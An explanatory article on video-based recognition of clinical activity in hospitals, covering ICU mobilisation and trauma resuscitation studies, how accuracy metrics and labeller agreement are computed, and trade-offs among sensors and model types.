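# Computer vision for recognising clinical activity in hospitals: resuscitation teams, ICU patient mobilisation and the limits of video-based monitoring

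## What these systems observe and how their accuracy is expressed

Clinical activity recognition uses cameras or depth sensors and a computer vision model to label what people in a hospital room are doing and when. In a simple installation, one wall-mounted sensor faces a bed in an intensive care unit (ICU) and records day and night. A model processes the images and logs events such as "patient moved to chair, 14:02, two staff". A nurse may record the same event in the patient's chart from memory an hour later, or not at all.

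In *A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities*, Yeung, Rinaldo and colleagues (2019) describe a system that used depth sensors, which record each point's distance from the sensor instead of its colour, in seven ICU rooms at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. One model detected four events (the patient getting into bed, out of bed, into a chair and out of a chair) and another counted the staff who helped. The first model detected 87.2% of the images that showed one of the four events, but the second counted the staff correctly in only 68.8% of events, and in 62% of those with two helpers. Most of the miscounts confused two helpers with three, probably because staff standing close together blocked one another from the sensor.

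### Gaps in the chart

ICU equipment continuously measures heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Davoudi, Shickel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potentials and Challenges of Pervasive Sensing in the Intensive Care Unit* that almost everything else about the patient's day is recorded only when a nurse has time to observe it and write it down. This includes mobility, agitation, pain, falls and patients pulling out their breathing tubes. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI*, cite estimates that nurses spend 37% of a shift on patient care and that physicians average ten visits per hospital stay. They work for LookDeep Health, a company that sells room cameras.

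How completely charts record clinical activity depends on the event. At a trauma centre in Portland, Oregon, research coordinators attended every trauma activation for a year and noted whether the team scanned the patient's chest or abdomen with ultrasound. Feuerherdt, Elman and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation of Extended Focused Assessment with Sonography in Trauma*, searched the charts of the 335 adults whose scan a coordinator had witnessed and found no record of it in 114 (34%). Staff were more likely to document the scan when the patient was in shock, or when a CT scan or surgery confirmed an injury, so a sample of scans taken from charts would over-represent the sickest patients. Charts can be more complete for routine care. *Accelerometric Trunk Sensors to Detect Changes of Body Positions in Immobile Patients* (2018) reports that staff charted about 82% of position changes for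 thirty immobile patients in neurological rehabilitation, and the remainder were movements the patients made by themselves.

Recorded times are also inexact. In *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* (2016), the times that staff entered in the hospital information system were off by a median of 2 minutes 51 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for staff using a tablet application. Both groups recorded a median of 83% of the interventions, so the application improved the timing of the records but not their completeness.

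A trained observer in the room is more accurate than the chart, but cannot stay around the clock and sometimes misses things. Feuerherdt and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinators may have overlooked scans in the more chaotic resuscitations, and that video might give a more accurate count.

Hospitals have their own reasons to want such records. Houston Methodist's *Bringing Ambient Intelligence to Inpatient Care* cites less manual auditing of quality measures, fewer falls and pressure injuries, and better accountability for patient care activities. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* lists both monitoring whether staff follow best practice and relieving them of paperwork, so the same camera can reduce a nurse's workload and audit their work. Vendors stress delays in documentation. According to Pennic (2026), in *LeanTaaS Acquires LookDeep Health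 to Connect In-Room Vision AI with Hospital Operations*, a patient may have lain still for twelve hours and already come to harm by the time the documentation shows it. This is a sales argument, although the tablet comparison is consistent with it.

### Three uses and the errors each can bear

Researchers use the log to count the type, frequency and duration of mobilisation (getting a critically ill patient moving, for example out of bed or into a chair) and study how these affect recovery. Yeung and colleagues cite a review that attributes the inconclusive results of many such studies to a shortage of good data. Scattered errors do limited harm to these counts, because missed events and false ones partly cancel and a researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total. Errors that fall more heavily on one group of patients are much more serious. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues,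 2026) applied a model to about 60,000 camera-hours from 280 ICU patients at Stanford Hospital and compared patients who had delirium, an acute state of confusion, with those who did not. Purposeful actions, such as handling an object, appeared in a median of 5.3% of observed minutes in the delirium group and 14.6% in the other. A gap that wide would remain even with considerable random error. But staff also touched the patients with delirium more often, and a clinician leaning over the bed can hide a patient's hands, so some of the gap could come from blocked camera views.

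*Established Time Goals Can Increase the Efficiency of Trauma Resuscitation* traces trauma video review, the practice of watching recordings of trauma care afterwards to improve it, to 1988. At its authors' children's trauma centre, staff who watched the recordings noticed how much time the team spent idle, and in 2018 the centre set time goals for the steps of a resuscitation. According to *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams*, a 2010 review, reading the medical notes misses 80% of the errors that reviewers find on video. A model can index the recordings for reviewers. Since a person watches each clip before drawing any conclusion, a false detection wastes a few seconds. A missed event is more serious, because nobody will look at that stretch of video. Durante and colleagues built TRACER for this purpose, with the detected actions on a timeline beneath the video and timestamps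 that a clinician can click.

They decided against continuous alerts because ICU staff already suffer from alarm fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms after too many false ones. Live alerts leave the least room for error because they must arrive while someone can still act, as with the fall-warning system that Emory Healthcare extended to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). Each false alert also takes a nurse away from another patient. Houston Methodist hopes that its cameras will reduce alarm fatigue. Whether they do depends on the share of alerts that are false, which can be high for rare events even when the model seldom errs.

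### From simulated trauma cases to general models

Work on these systems began in the trauma room. Chakraborty and Elgammal (2011) of Rutgers University tested whether one ceiling camera could produce a transcript of a resuscitation, here the first minutes of team treatment of a severely injured patient, in *Video based Activity Recognition in a Trauma Center*. The transcript was to list each procedure with its start time and duration. Chakraborty, Elgammal and Burd (2013) developed the approach further in *Video based activity recognition in trauma resuscitation*.

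Their software started with observations of the patient's pose, movement in the scene, the clinicians' motions and the positions of devices. It combined these into intermediate attributes, such as a hand grasping an object, and the researchers expressed each procedure as a logical statement about attributes in space and time. For example, a rule might be that if a hand holds a laryngoscope near the patient's head, the team is placing a breathing tube. Software often misjudges hands and objects in video, and strict rules would fail at the first mistake. The researchers therefore used a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight, so that a broken rule makes a conclusion less probable but not impossible. The software then used the weighted rules and uncertain observations to infer the most consistent sequence of procedures for the recording.

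Both papers used videos of simulated resuscitations, so their results showed little more than feasibility. In 2020, Zhang, Gu and colleagues at Rutgers and the Children's National hospital in Washington used recordings of actual trauma resuscitations. Their model predicts several activities at once, because a trauma team usually does several things at once. It then smooths the predictions over time.

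Meanwhile, other groups began putting depth sensors in ICUs. Yeung and colleagues built on what they describe as the first step, a 2017 study by Ma and colleagues that gave patients in a single ICU room a numeric mobility level. *The Intelligent ICU Pilot Study* (2018) combined a high-resolution camera, accelerometers on the wrist, ankle and arm, and light and sound sensors to monitor 22 patients with and without delirium. The 2019 study in Salt Lake City extended the depth-sensor work to seven rooms and to events with a beginning and an end. Researchers have also applied computer vision to hand hygiene in corridors, the stages of an operation and falls.

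Lindroth, Nalaie and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, listed five firms that sold fall monitoring to hospitals and found little peer-reviewed work on whether the products were effective. LookDeep's paper later supplied part of the missing evidence, with data from 11 hospitals and more than 300 patients at high risk of falling. The company's cameras analyse one image per second, detect people, beds and chairs, and apply simple rules to what they detect. For example, a patient counts as alone when the software detects fewer than two people on average and one of them is a patient. The American Hospital Association's *Why Health Systems Are Increasingly Investing in Smart Rooms* (2026) reports that AdventHealth aims to have smart-room equipment, including computer vision cameras, in 13,000 rooms across 57 hospitals by the end of 2026.

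All of the ICU and ward models described so far needed labelled hospital video for training. A vision-language model, a general model that takes images or video with a written instruction and answers in text, can be used without this training. TRACER gives such a model one minute of ICU video and an instruction to identify which of 15 actions occurred. Durante and colleagues compared nine models from 2025 and 2026 on this task. They avoided training partly for legal and practical reasons, since a hospital cannot easily share a model fitted to protected patient records.

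### Measures of accuracy

Researchers score a model by comparing its output with a reference standard, the labels that people have given to the same video. In an invented example, a camera records a room for ten hours at one image per second, and reviewers find ten transfers out of bed, each lasting ten seconds. The model labels twelve ten-second periods as transfers, and eight of them are correct.

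Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real events that the model finds. If ten events occur and it finds eight, its sensitivity is 80%. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. If it makes twelve detections and eight are correct, its precision is 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.73 in this example. It is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be, so a model must do well on both measures to get a high F1 score. These errors are mild for a researcher who wants only the total number of events, because multiplying the twelve detections by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity gives the true ten, provided that both rates hold for the patients in question.

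Researchers need a rule for counting a detection as correct, because a detection rarely starts and stops exactly when the label does. The usual rule uses temporal overlap (tIoU), which is the time shared by the predicted and labelled events divided by the total time the two cover. Suppose each of the eight correct detections starts and ends three seconds late. Each prediction then shares seven seconds with its label, and the two together cover thirteen, an overlap of 0.54. If the researchers require an overlap of at least 0.5, all eight count. If they require 0.6, none does, and sensitivity drops from 80% to zero although the model's output has not changed, so an event score is hard to interpret without its overlap threshold.

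Event-level scoring, used above, scores each whole occurrence once, while frame-level scoring scores every image separately. The ten hours contain 36,000 images, 100 of which show a transfer. The model flags 120 images, 56 of which show a transfer.

| Measure | Event level (overlap of at least 0.5) | Frame level |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8 of 10 = 80% | 56 of 100 = 56% |
| Precision | 8 of 12 = 67% | 56 of 120 = 47% |
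| F1 score | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Specificity | no natural count | 35,836 of 35,900 = 99.8% |

Specificity is the share of frames or periods without the event that the model leaves unflagged. It has no obvious event-level value, because there is no way to count transfers that did not happen. Researchers can instead divide the recording into periods. If the four false detections fall in four different minutes out of the 590 without a transfer, specificity is 99.3%, even though a third of the detections are wrong.

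Frame scores are lower here because the detections run late, but long events can raise them. The labelled events in the Salt Lake City data lasted from 0.5 to 123.9 seconds, so the longest counts about 250 times as much as the shortest in a frame-level score. Yeung and colleagues reported a frame-level sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 89.2%. When they merged the frames into events, the model identified the right activity and came within 15% of the labelled duration for 58.1% of events. Gabriel and colleagues tested detection of "patient alone" on single images, where the F1 score was 0.92, and against second-by-second logs of ten patients, where the average accuracy was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.15. These are different measures, so the size of the drop is not exact, but the second is closer to what a ward would experience over a whole day.

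Most models attach a confidence to each detection, and the user chooses the threshold above which a detection counts. Average precision is the precision for one activity averaged over all thresholds. Suppose the twelve invented detections are ranked from most to least confident, and the correct ones are at places 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12. One common method adds the precision at each of those eight places and divides by the ten real events, which gives 0.71. If the four false detections had been the most confident, average precision would be 0.39, but the F1 score for the full list would be the same. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all activities. The area under the curve (AUC), which also covers all thresholds, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen frame with the event above one without it.

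Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is the easiest figure to misread. In the invented recording, the model labels 99.7% of frames correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would score very slightly higher. To guard against this, Durante and colleagues report a baseline that always gives the most common answer, which reaches 77.7% accuracy. The best vision-language model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 84.8%, with a precision of 78.3%, a sensitivity of 61.0% and an F1 score of 68.6 on a scale of 100. The smaller Qwen3-VL had 78.0% accuracy and the highest precision in the comparison, 84.8%, but it missed three of every four actions.

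## Choosing the events and labelling the video

Sensitivity, precision and F1 scores are all calculated as if the human labels were correct. If two people watching the same video cannot agree on whether an event happened, or when, a model's score for that event means little. Anyone planning a system therefore needs to decide what to label, and who will label it, before choosing a camera or a model.

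### Events that suit a camera

The event must be visible to the sensor that the hospital will install. A trauma team following the standard protocol begins with a primary survey, which finds and treats immediate threats to life, and then does a secondary survey, a head-to-toe examination for other injuries. Zhang, Marsic and Burd (2021), in *Real-time medical phase recognition using long-term video understanding and progress gate method*, trained a model to recognise these and three other phases in depth video. People watching the depth video had most difficulty seeing where the primary survey ended and the secondary began, and the model did worst on the same two phases. Villarreal, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Trauma Video Review With Computer Vision*, worked with a video review group from several institutions to define phases that a viewer can tell apart: pre-arrival, paramedic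 handover, acute resuscitation and pre-departure. These phases are easier to label, but they would not show a reviewer whether the team started the secondary survey too early.

Omissions and speech are even harder to label. In *Reliability of the safety threats and adverse events in trauma (STAT) taxonomy*, reviewers looked for adverse events in trauma recordings. The most common were failure to measure the patient's temperature and inadequate protective equipment (86.7% each), followed by failures of closed-loop communication (76.7%), in which the receiver of an instruction repeats it back. A camera without a microphone cannot capture these communication failures. A labeller has to watch the whole recording and know what a temperature measurement looks like to establish that nobody took one.

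Small disagreements about timing matter more for brief events. Yeung and colleagues found that getting out of bed took 13.5 seconds on average and getting out of a chair only 2.7. If one labeller marks both the start and the end half a second later than another, the temporal overlap between their labels is 0.93 for the average bed exit but 0.69 for the average chair exit. The trauma activities that Zhang, Li and colleagues chose to recognise in *Focusing on What Matters* all last more than 30 seconds, so timing is less of a problem. Two of them are hard to see because the objects involved, the needle for an intravenous line and the probe of a thermometer, each fill much less than 5% of the picture.

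Finding rare events takes many hours of video. Yeung and colleagues recorded seven rooms around the clock for two months, up to 10,000 hours of video, and obtained 563 mobilisation events averaging nine seconds each, or about one event every 18 hours. Durante and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 397 one-minute clips with varied levels of activity. Even so, the two most common of their 15 bedside actions appeared in about 70% of the clips and the rarest in fewer than 5%, or under 20 clips. Two categories, physical restraint by a clinician and miscellaneous torso movements, had too few examples to evaluate separately. All the actions are rarer in ordinary ICU footage than in these clips, so a larger share of a model's detections would be false on the ward.

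### Making the labels

At LDS Hospital, nurses used a web application to flag the approximate time whenever they saw a patient get into or out of a bed or chair. Three trained research assistants then searched only the flagged periods, marked exactly when each event began and ended, and counted the staff who helped. One assistant reviewed each event, and all three labelled a shared subset so that Yeung and colleagues could compare their labels. The final labelled footage totalled only 5.7 hours.

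Clinicians also acted out transfers in two of the ICU rooms and in a simulation room at Stanford, adding 318 events in short, scripted recordings that took little time to label. Training on these recordings raised the model's mean sensitivity from 82.9% to 87.2%. The researchers tested the model only on video of patients.

In a crowded trauma room, a label may also need to identify who is doing what. Zhang and colleagues wanted a box around every person in one image per second, and a label for what each person was doing. Their recordings lasted 25 minutes on average, or about 1,500 images, and labelling one recording by hand took 7.25 hours. They drew boxes by hand in 200 images and used these to adapt an existing detector, which drew the rest. Experts still labelled the activities, but the time per recording fell to about an hour, which reduced the work for the 40 training videos from 290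 hours to about 40. If the detector misses someone, that person gets no activity label unless an expert notices.

Researchers guard against one labeller's mistakes in different ways. Durante and colleagues had one annotator label each clip and another verify or correct the label. This takes less work than labelling everything twice, but someone who can see an existing label may accept a doubtful one. Zhang, Marsic and Burd had three clinicians label each of 183 trauma videos independently and resolve disagreements by consensus. In *The Effect of Availability of Manpower on Trauma Resuscitation Times*, at least two investigators timed the first ten videos separately to standardise their definitions, and after that one person viewed each video. Nobody reviewed a resuscitation they had taken part in.

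### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest check is the share of labels on which two people agree, but people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To audit the TRACER labels, one of the researchers relabelled 20 randomly chosen clips without seeing the existing labels or any model's predictions. Each clip had 15 yes-or-no questions, and 92.7% of the 300 answers matched. The published figures are consistent with both sets of labels containing about 26% "yes" answers. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes 7% of the time and both say no 55% of the time, so they would agree on about 62% of the questions. The observed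 agreement is 31.2 points above chance, out of a possible 38.5, which gives a kappa of 0.81.

Yeung and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two labellers, and obtained 0.894 for individual images. In the study by Villarreal and colleagues, annotators labelled 30 of 95 trauma videos and reached a mean temporal overlap of 0.89. The figures are close, but temporal overlap, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance. For a five-minute phase, an overlap of 0.89 could mean that one labeller ended it 33 seconds before the other.

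| Study | What people labelled | Who or what was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and colleagues | Four mobilisation events, image by image | Three research assistants, on a shared subset | Fleiss's kappa 0.894 |
| Durante and colleagues | 15 bedside actions, minute by minute | Blind relabelling of 20 clips against the final labels | 92.7%; kappa 0.81 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.87) |
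| Villarreal and colleagues | Trauma phases and procedures | Expert annotators, on 30 videos | Mean temporal overlap 0.89 |
| *Reliability of the safety threats and adverse events in trauma (STAT) taxonomy* | Adverse events in nine categories | Video reviewers | 0.94 overall; Gwet's AC1 0.82 to 0.99 by category |

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that suits very rare or very common events. Suppose two labellers each flag four of 100 clips, with only two clips in common. They agree on 96 clips, yet kappa is only 0.48, because two people who almost always say no will often agree by chance. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 for the same labels. The high AC1 values for adverse events therefore do not show that the trauma reviewers were more consistent than the ICU labellers.

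Agreement on rare events can also be poor even when the figure for all events is high. An action that occurs in 5% of clips would appear in about one of the 20 clips in the TRACER audit, so the kappa of 0.81 is almost no evidence of agreement on that action. The ICU figure of 0.894 comes from periods that nurses had already flagged. It shows that the assistants marked similar start and end times when they knew roughly where to look, but it doesn't show whether they would have found the same events in unflagged video.

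Agreement between labellers roughly limits how precisely a model's score can be interpreted. The best model in the TRACER comparison differed from the labels on 15.2% of answers, about twice the 7.3% for the human relabelling, so it has clear room to improve. If a model differed from the labels no more often than a second person did, further gains on the same test could mean only that it had learned the first labeller's habits. High agreement also does not make the labels correct, since people who follow the same faulty rule will agree.

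### Video against notes made in the room

Labelling from video assumes that the recording is the best available record. *Trauma video review outperforms prospective real-time data collection* (2022) tested this for resuscitative thoracotomy, in which the team opens the chest of a patient who is dying of an injury. The study covered 51 patients at one urban trauma centre, 90% of them with gunshot wounds. Trained research assistants recorded the timing of each step as it happened, and reviewers later took the same times from video. The assistants' records lacked 34% to 63% of the times, depending on the step, compared with 0% to 8% for the video reviews. The times the assistants did record had a bias of 10% to 43% relative to the video.

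The researchers concluded that audiovisual recording should be the gold standard for studying time-sensitive care in resuscitation. The missing data strongly support this, because blank fields can be counted without relying on the video times. The bias figures are weaker evidence, since the researchers calculated them by assuming that the video times were right. Reviewers can also misjudge a moment, for instance when someone's back hides the incision. Thoracotomy is also an extreme case, with many steps in a few minutes. Video probably has a smaller advantage for slow, routine care such as turning an immobile patient, which staff can chart more completely.

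### Where the labels go wrong

Flagging saves thousands of hours, but it leaves out every event that no nurse saw or had time to report. The missing events are unlikely to be a random sample. Only 7% of the labelled events at LDS Hospital involved a patient moving without help, and a patient who gets up alone is the least likely to be seen. These patients matter most to a ward that wants to prevent falls. Nobody labelled the unflagged hours, so a team also cannot use them to measure how many false detections the model would make in a day. A team can estimate the size of both problems by having someone watch a random sample of unflagged hours from start to finish.

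Vague boundaries cause errors even when everyone sees the event. Zhang, Marsic and Burd wrote a start and an end rule for each phase of a resuscitation. The secondary survey, for example, ends with the last task in the normal course of the examination, so a clinician who returns minutes later to look at an injury again does not extend it. But they give two different ends for the pre-arrival phase: when the patient enters the room, and when the team moves the patient from the stretcher to the bed. Labellers who followed different versions would disagree about where the phase ends in every case. They also divided each video into 32-second clips and gave each clip the label of the phase that filled most of it, so a clip that spans a change of phase can contain up to 16 seconds with the wrong label. In *Automatic recognition of anatomical structures and surgical phases*, a study of robotic surgery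 on the oesophagus, recognition errors also occurred mainly near transitions between phases.

Researchers have to decide how to count footage that is too poor to judge. Durante and colleagues let their models answer "unable to identify" and left those answers out of the accuracy scores. This made no practical difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gave the answer once in 29,775 labels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for about 3% of labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 84.4% accurate on the rest, compared with 82.3% for Flash Lite. If every omitted answer counted as an error, its accuracy would fall to about 81.9%, below Flash Lite's. When the researchers ran Flash Lite on their 280 patients, they treated "unable to identify" as "no". Flash Lite never gave that answer in a sample of 198,810 labels, although staff and equipment must sometimes have blocked the view. The record probably marks some actions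 as not done because the camera could not see them.

The labellers' training matters more for some events than for others. A research assistant can learn to recognise a patient leaving a bed, but telling the last task of a secondary survey from a later re-examination takes knowledge of trauma care, and clinicians' time is scarce. Written rules may partly make up for a lack of clinical knowledge. *Surgical reporting for laparoscopic cholecystectomy based on phase annotation* describes how researchers in Munich checked this on recordings of gallbladder operations. A surgeon who had performed more than 10,000 of these operations labelled 15 videos, and a scientist without surgical experience labelled the same videos by following fixed rules. The researchers then compared the scientist's labels, and a model's, with the surgeon's. A hospital could do the same with a few of its own recordings before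 deciding who should label the rest.

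## Choosing the sensor and the model

The labels a team has chosen limit which sensors it can use. "Patient in chair" depends only on shapes and positions, but "staff placed an intravenous line" requires an image sharp enough to show a needle. A model cannot recover information the sensor did not record, and changing the sensor later usually means labelling new video.

### What each sensor records

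A colour (RGB) camera records ordinary video. A near-infrared camera makes a grey image from light just beyond the visible range, a thermal camera records the heat that people and objects give off, and a depth sensor measures distance. Before colour video is stored, software can blur faces or keep only a skeleton, a set of points marking the shoulders, elbows, hips and other joints.

| Video | Faces | Small tools | Screens | Darkness | Distance |
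|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Visible | Visible if they cover enough pixels | Visible | Poor | Detail shrinks |
| Near-infrared | Visible, in grey | Visible, without colour | Varies by camera | Works | Detail shrinks |
| Depth | Rough shape | Mostly lost | Lost | Works if the sensor projects its own light | Error usually grows |
| Thermal | Rough outline | Mostly lost | Lost | Works | Detail shrinks quickly |
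| Colour, faces blurred | Removed | Visible except near the face | Visible | Poor | Detail shrinks |
| Skeleton only | Removed | Lost | Lost | Depends on the original video | Depends on the original video |

Removing the face does not settle whether someone could still recognise the patient, which is a matter for the section on privacy.

Depth cameras differ widely in accuracy. In *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring*, Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) pointed four of them at a flat target one to five metres away. The Femto Bolt's average error stayed between 11 and 18 millimetres in normal light and never exceeded 24 millimetres in very low light. The OAK-D Pro was wrong by more than 1.4 metres at five metres. The ZED 2 calculates distance by comparing two ordinary images, and its errors grew noticeably as the light fell, so a depth camera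 may not work well in the dark. Over two hours, the readings of the OAK-D Pro and the ZED 2 also drifted more in warmer rooms. A hospital planning to run a sensor for months should check its accuracy after the sensor has warmed up.

*Summarization of ICU Patient Motion from Multimodal Multiview Videos* (2017) describes a depth sensor that, at two metres, could resolve 3.5 millimetres across the image but only 30 millimetres in depth. In a hospital bed, a tube lying on a sheet or a foot moving under a thick blanket can produce a depth difference smaller than 30 millimetres.

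*Depth-Based Intervention Detection in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Using Vision Transformers* (Hajj-Ali, Souley Dosso and colleagues, 2024) describes models that detect from a single image whether anyone is reaching in to care for a newborn, using data from 27 babies in intensive care. Depth images could mislead a model when a nurse's hands were level with the mattress, a clinician's head blocked the view, or ventilator equipment resembled an arm. An older type of network had an F1 score of 0.73 with colour and depth together but only 0.47 with depth alone. A newer type, a vision transformer, reached 0.88 with depth alone, so much of the apparent weakness of depth came from the older network. However, the researchers did not train the transformer on colour images, so the study does not show that depth is as good as colour.

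Detecting small tools requires high resolution, which the model's input size often limits before the camera does. If a picture covers four metres of a room, a thermometer probe one centimetre wide would be about five pixels wide in the 1,920-pixel-wide video that Durante and colleagues recorded. It would be about one and a half pixels wide in the 608-pixel-wide images used by the detector that Gabriel and colleagues describe, and about half a pixel wide at the neonatal model's input width of 224 pixels. A sharper camera would not help either model unless the software first cropped the picture to the area of interest.

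Thermal cameras work in the dark, but according to *Non-contact Multimodal Indoor Human Monitoring Systems* (2023), there are few public thermal datasets and few models trained on them, so a hospital would probably have to label more of its own video. Very coarse sensors also limit how finely a model can distinguish activities. In *OrganicHAR*, Patidar, Arakawa and colleagues (2025) combined a thermal camera reduced to 10 by 10 pixels with radar and a laser scanner in kitchens where 12 people made breakfast. The system distinguished four or five broad activities with 79% accuracy. To distinguish eight or nine, with 73% accuracy, it also needed depth, body pose and a wrist motion sensor.

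Face blurring matters little for detecting large objects. The newest LookDeep detector's F1 scores on blurred and unblurred images differed by only 0.02. Blurring would matter more for newborn resuscitation. Guerriero, Engan and Meinich-Bache (2026) needed to tell whether a suction tube was in the baby's mouth or nose, which a face blur would cover (*Can Local Vision-Language Models improve Activity Recognition over Vision Transformers?*).

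A skeleton also leaves out the bed, the chair and anything in a person's hand. Dadashzadeh and colleagues found that software located the joints about equally well in the flat images from all the cameras they tested. When they used depth readings to calculate positions in the room, the average error per joint ranged from 10 to 37 centimetres, depending on the camera. They filmed one healthy man walking, turning and sitting down, so the errors would probably be larger for a patient lying under a blanket.

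### Placement and blocked views

At LDS Hospital, each of the seven rooms had one wall-mounted sensor facing the bed. When staff blocked it, there was no other view, and Yeung and colleagues proposed adding viewpoints to reduce the errors in counting helpers. A ceiling camera films from above people's heads, but a clinician who bends over the patient can still hide the work. A fisheye lens can cover a whole room from one point on the ceiling, but it bends straight lines and shrinks whatever is near the edge of the image, so a model trained on ordinary pictures will usually need further training.

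Manufacturers' specifications are an unreliable guide to what a camera will cover. The ZED 2 has a specified horizontal field of view of 110 degrees, but Dadashzadeh and colleagues measured 82 degrees at one common resolution. At a distance of 3 metres, the camera therefore covers a width of 5.2 metres instead of 8.6. The Femto Bolt, mounted at 2.2 metres, could not keep a person 1.8 metres tall fully in view at every distance from 1.5 to 5 metres, whatever its tilt. Mounting height had little effect on accuracy within the range they tested, 1.8 to 2.2 metres.

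LookDeep mounts its cameras on mobile carts, which staff can move to any patient at risk of falling, so the angle and distance to the bed vary from patient to patient. Gabriel and colleagues report that detection stayed reliable across these positions, but they had no fixed cameras for comparison. Fixed cameras can also miss footage or be badly aimed. Durante and colleagues selected 280 patients and excluded 782 others because the two cameras had not recorded the whole stay, and 181 because the cameras were not centred on the bed.

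A second camera helps only if the software combines the views sensibly. Durante and colleagues counted an action as present if the model detected it in either view. Suppose that, from each camera, the model detects 60% of the real actions and makes false detections in 5% of the minutes without an action, and that the errors are independent between cameras. The combined record would contain 84% of the real actions, but nearly 10% of the minutes without an action would have a false detection. The researchers scored the model on clips from single cameras, so the accuracy they report does not describe the combined record.

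*Logi-PAR* (Zarar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how reliable each camera view is for each fact, such as "bed rail down", and gives the clearer view more weight. This can reduce the effect of a blocked camera, provided the model recognises the blockage.

Cameras outside a drawn curtain cannot record what happens behind it. Radar can detect movement through the fabric, but not what staff are doing. The log should mark periods when the curtain is drawn as unobserved, because otherwise it will look as if the patient received no care.

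### Processing on the device or on a server

LookDeep's units process one image per second on a small processor in the room. Processing images there reduces delay and the amount of video that leaves the room. The units send the detections to a cloud database, along with some blurred images for labelling. The low frame rate is a drawback for brief events, since the average chair exit at LDS Hospital would appear in about three images. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher frame rates could strain the hardware.

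Durante and colleagues instead used Google's Gemini models, with one request per camera per minute, or 2,880 a day for each patient. Their data agreement did not allow them to process patient data with any other company's proprietary models. A hospital could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, but the best one in their comparison had an F1 score of 48.4 out of 100, compared with 68.6 for the best Gemini model. Cloud services can also reject clinical video. Guerriero and colleagues found that content filters mistook ventilation and stimulation (rubbing the baby's torso) for violence, even though the baby was a manikin.

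### One bedside event in three kinds of model

In an invented example, a nurse starts helping a patient sit up in bed at 14:02:10. The patient is upright by 14:02:20, and the nurse leaves the room at 14:02:40. Ward staff want to know that the patient sat up with one person's help and has been alone since 14:02:40. Each of the three common types of model would record only part of this.

| Time | Frame network with recurrent layer | Detector with rules | Prompted vision-language model |
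|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 to 14:02:20 | "Sitting up", with start and end, if people labelled this activity for training | "Supervised by staff", with movement in the bed | "Changes position" and "clinician touches patient", for the minute as a whole |
| 14:02:40 | Nothing, unless "alone" is also a trained label | "Patient alone", within a few seconds | Possibly a phrase in the written summary |
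| From 14:03 | Nothing | "Patient alone" continues | No clinician contact, which could also mean a nurse standing at the monitor |

### A network for each frame and a layer that links them

In Yeung and colleagues' model, an image network turns each depth image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, such as an upright shape on the bed. The network had learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs before the researchers adapted it to depth images. A recurrent layer, which carries information between frames, then processes 64 of these lists forwards and backwards, and the model scores every frame for each activity. The researchers combined the scores from six such models and joined neighbouring frames with the same activity into events.

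The recurrent layer matters because sitting up and lying down contain similar images in opposite order. *Infant Care Video Dataset for Classification of Interventions Using Transformers* (Bogdanov and Green, 2026) shows how much order can contribute. Its clips show 12 kinds of newborn care performed on a manikin, including covering the baby with a blanket and uncovering it. A model that linked frames over time identified 94% of the clips correctly, but a version given a single frame identified only 23%. Only two people performed the care, so the 94% is weak evidence of how the model would perform with new staff.

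The same experiment shows a weakness with activities made up of smaller ones. The better model recognised only 41% of nappy changes and labelled most of the others as nappy removals. In the bedside example, a model trained on both sitting up and getting out of bed could confuse them, because sitting up is the first part of getting out of bed. With Yeung and colleagues' four labels, a patient who only sits up should produce no event, but if the nurse helps the patient to the edge of the bed, the model might record a bed exit that never happened.

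The fixed window of 64 frames is another limit. The frames at LDS Hospital came at about five per second, so a window covers 13 seconds, roughly the length of an average bed exit. The longest transfer took 124 seconds and would span more than nine windows. Because the layer also processes frames in reverse order, a live system would have to wait for later frames before labelling the current one. Models for trauma rooms use much longer stretches of video, and some follow each person separately.

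This design suits a short, stable list of activities that a hospital wants to time exactly. The image network that Yeung and colleagues used is small by current standards, and Bogdanov and Green trained their larger video model in about three hours on one graphics processor. Labelling costs far more than computing, and each new activity needs new examples. Errors are hard to trace because the model scores each frame without explaining the score. If a nurse's back hides the patient halfway through an activity, a reviewer will see the score drop but must watch the video to find out why. The trained weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, are also hard to share because they may retain details of the patient data.

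### Boxes round people and rules about the boxes

LookDeep's software draws a box round every person, bed and chair in an image and classifies each person as patient, staff or other. It separately measures how much each part of the picture has moved since the previous image. Written rules then turn the boxes into statements, such as "patient alone" when the average count of people is below two. The software smooths these statements over five seconds to remove brief detection errors.

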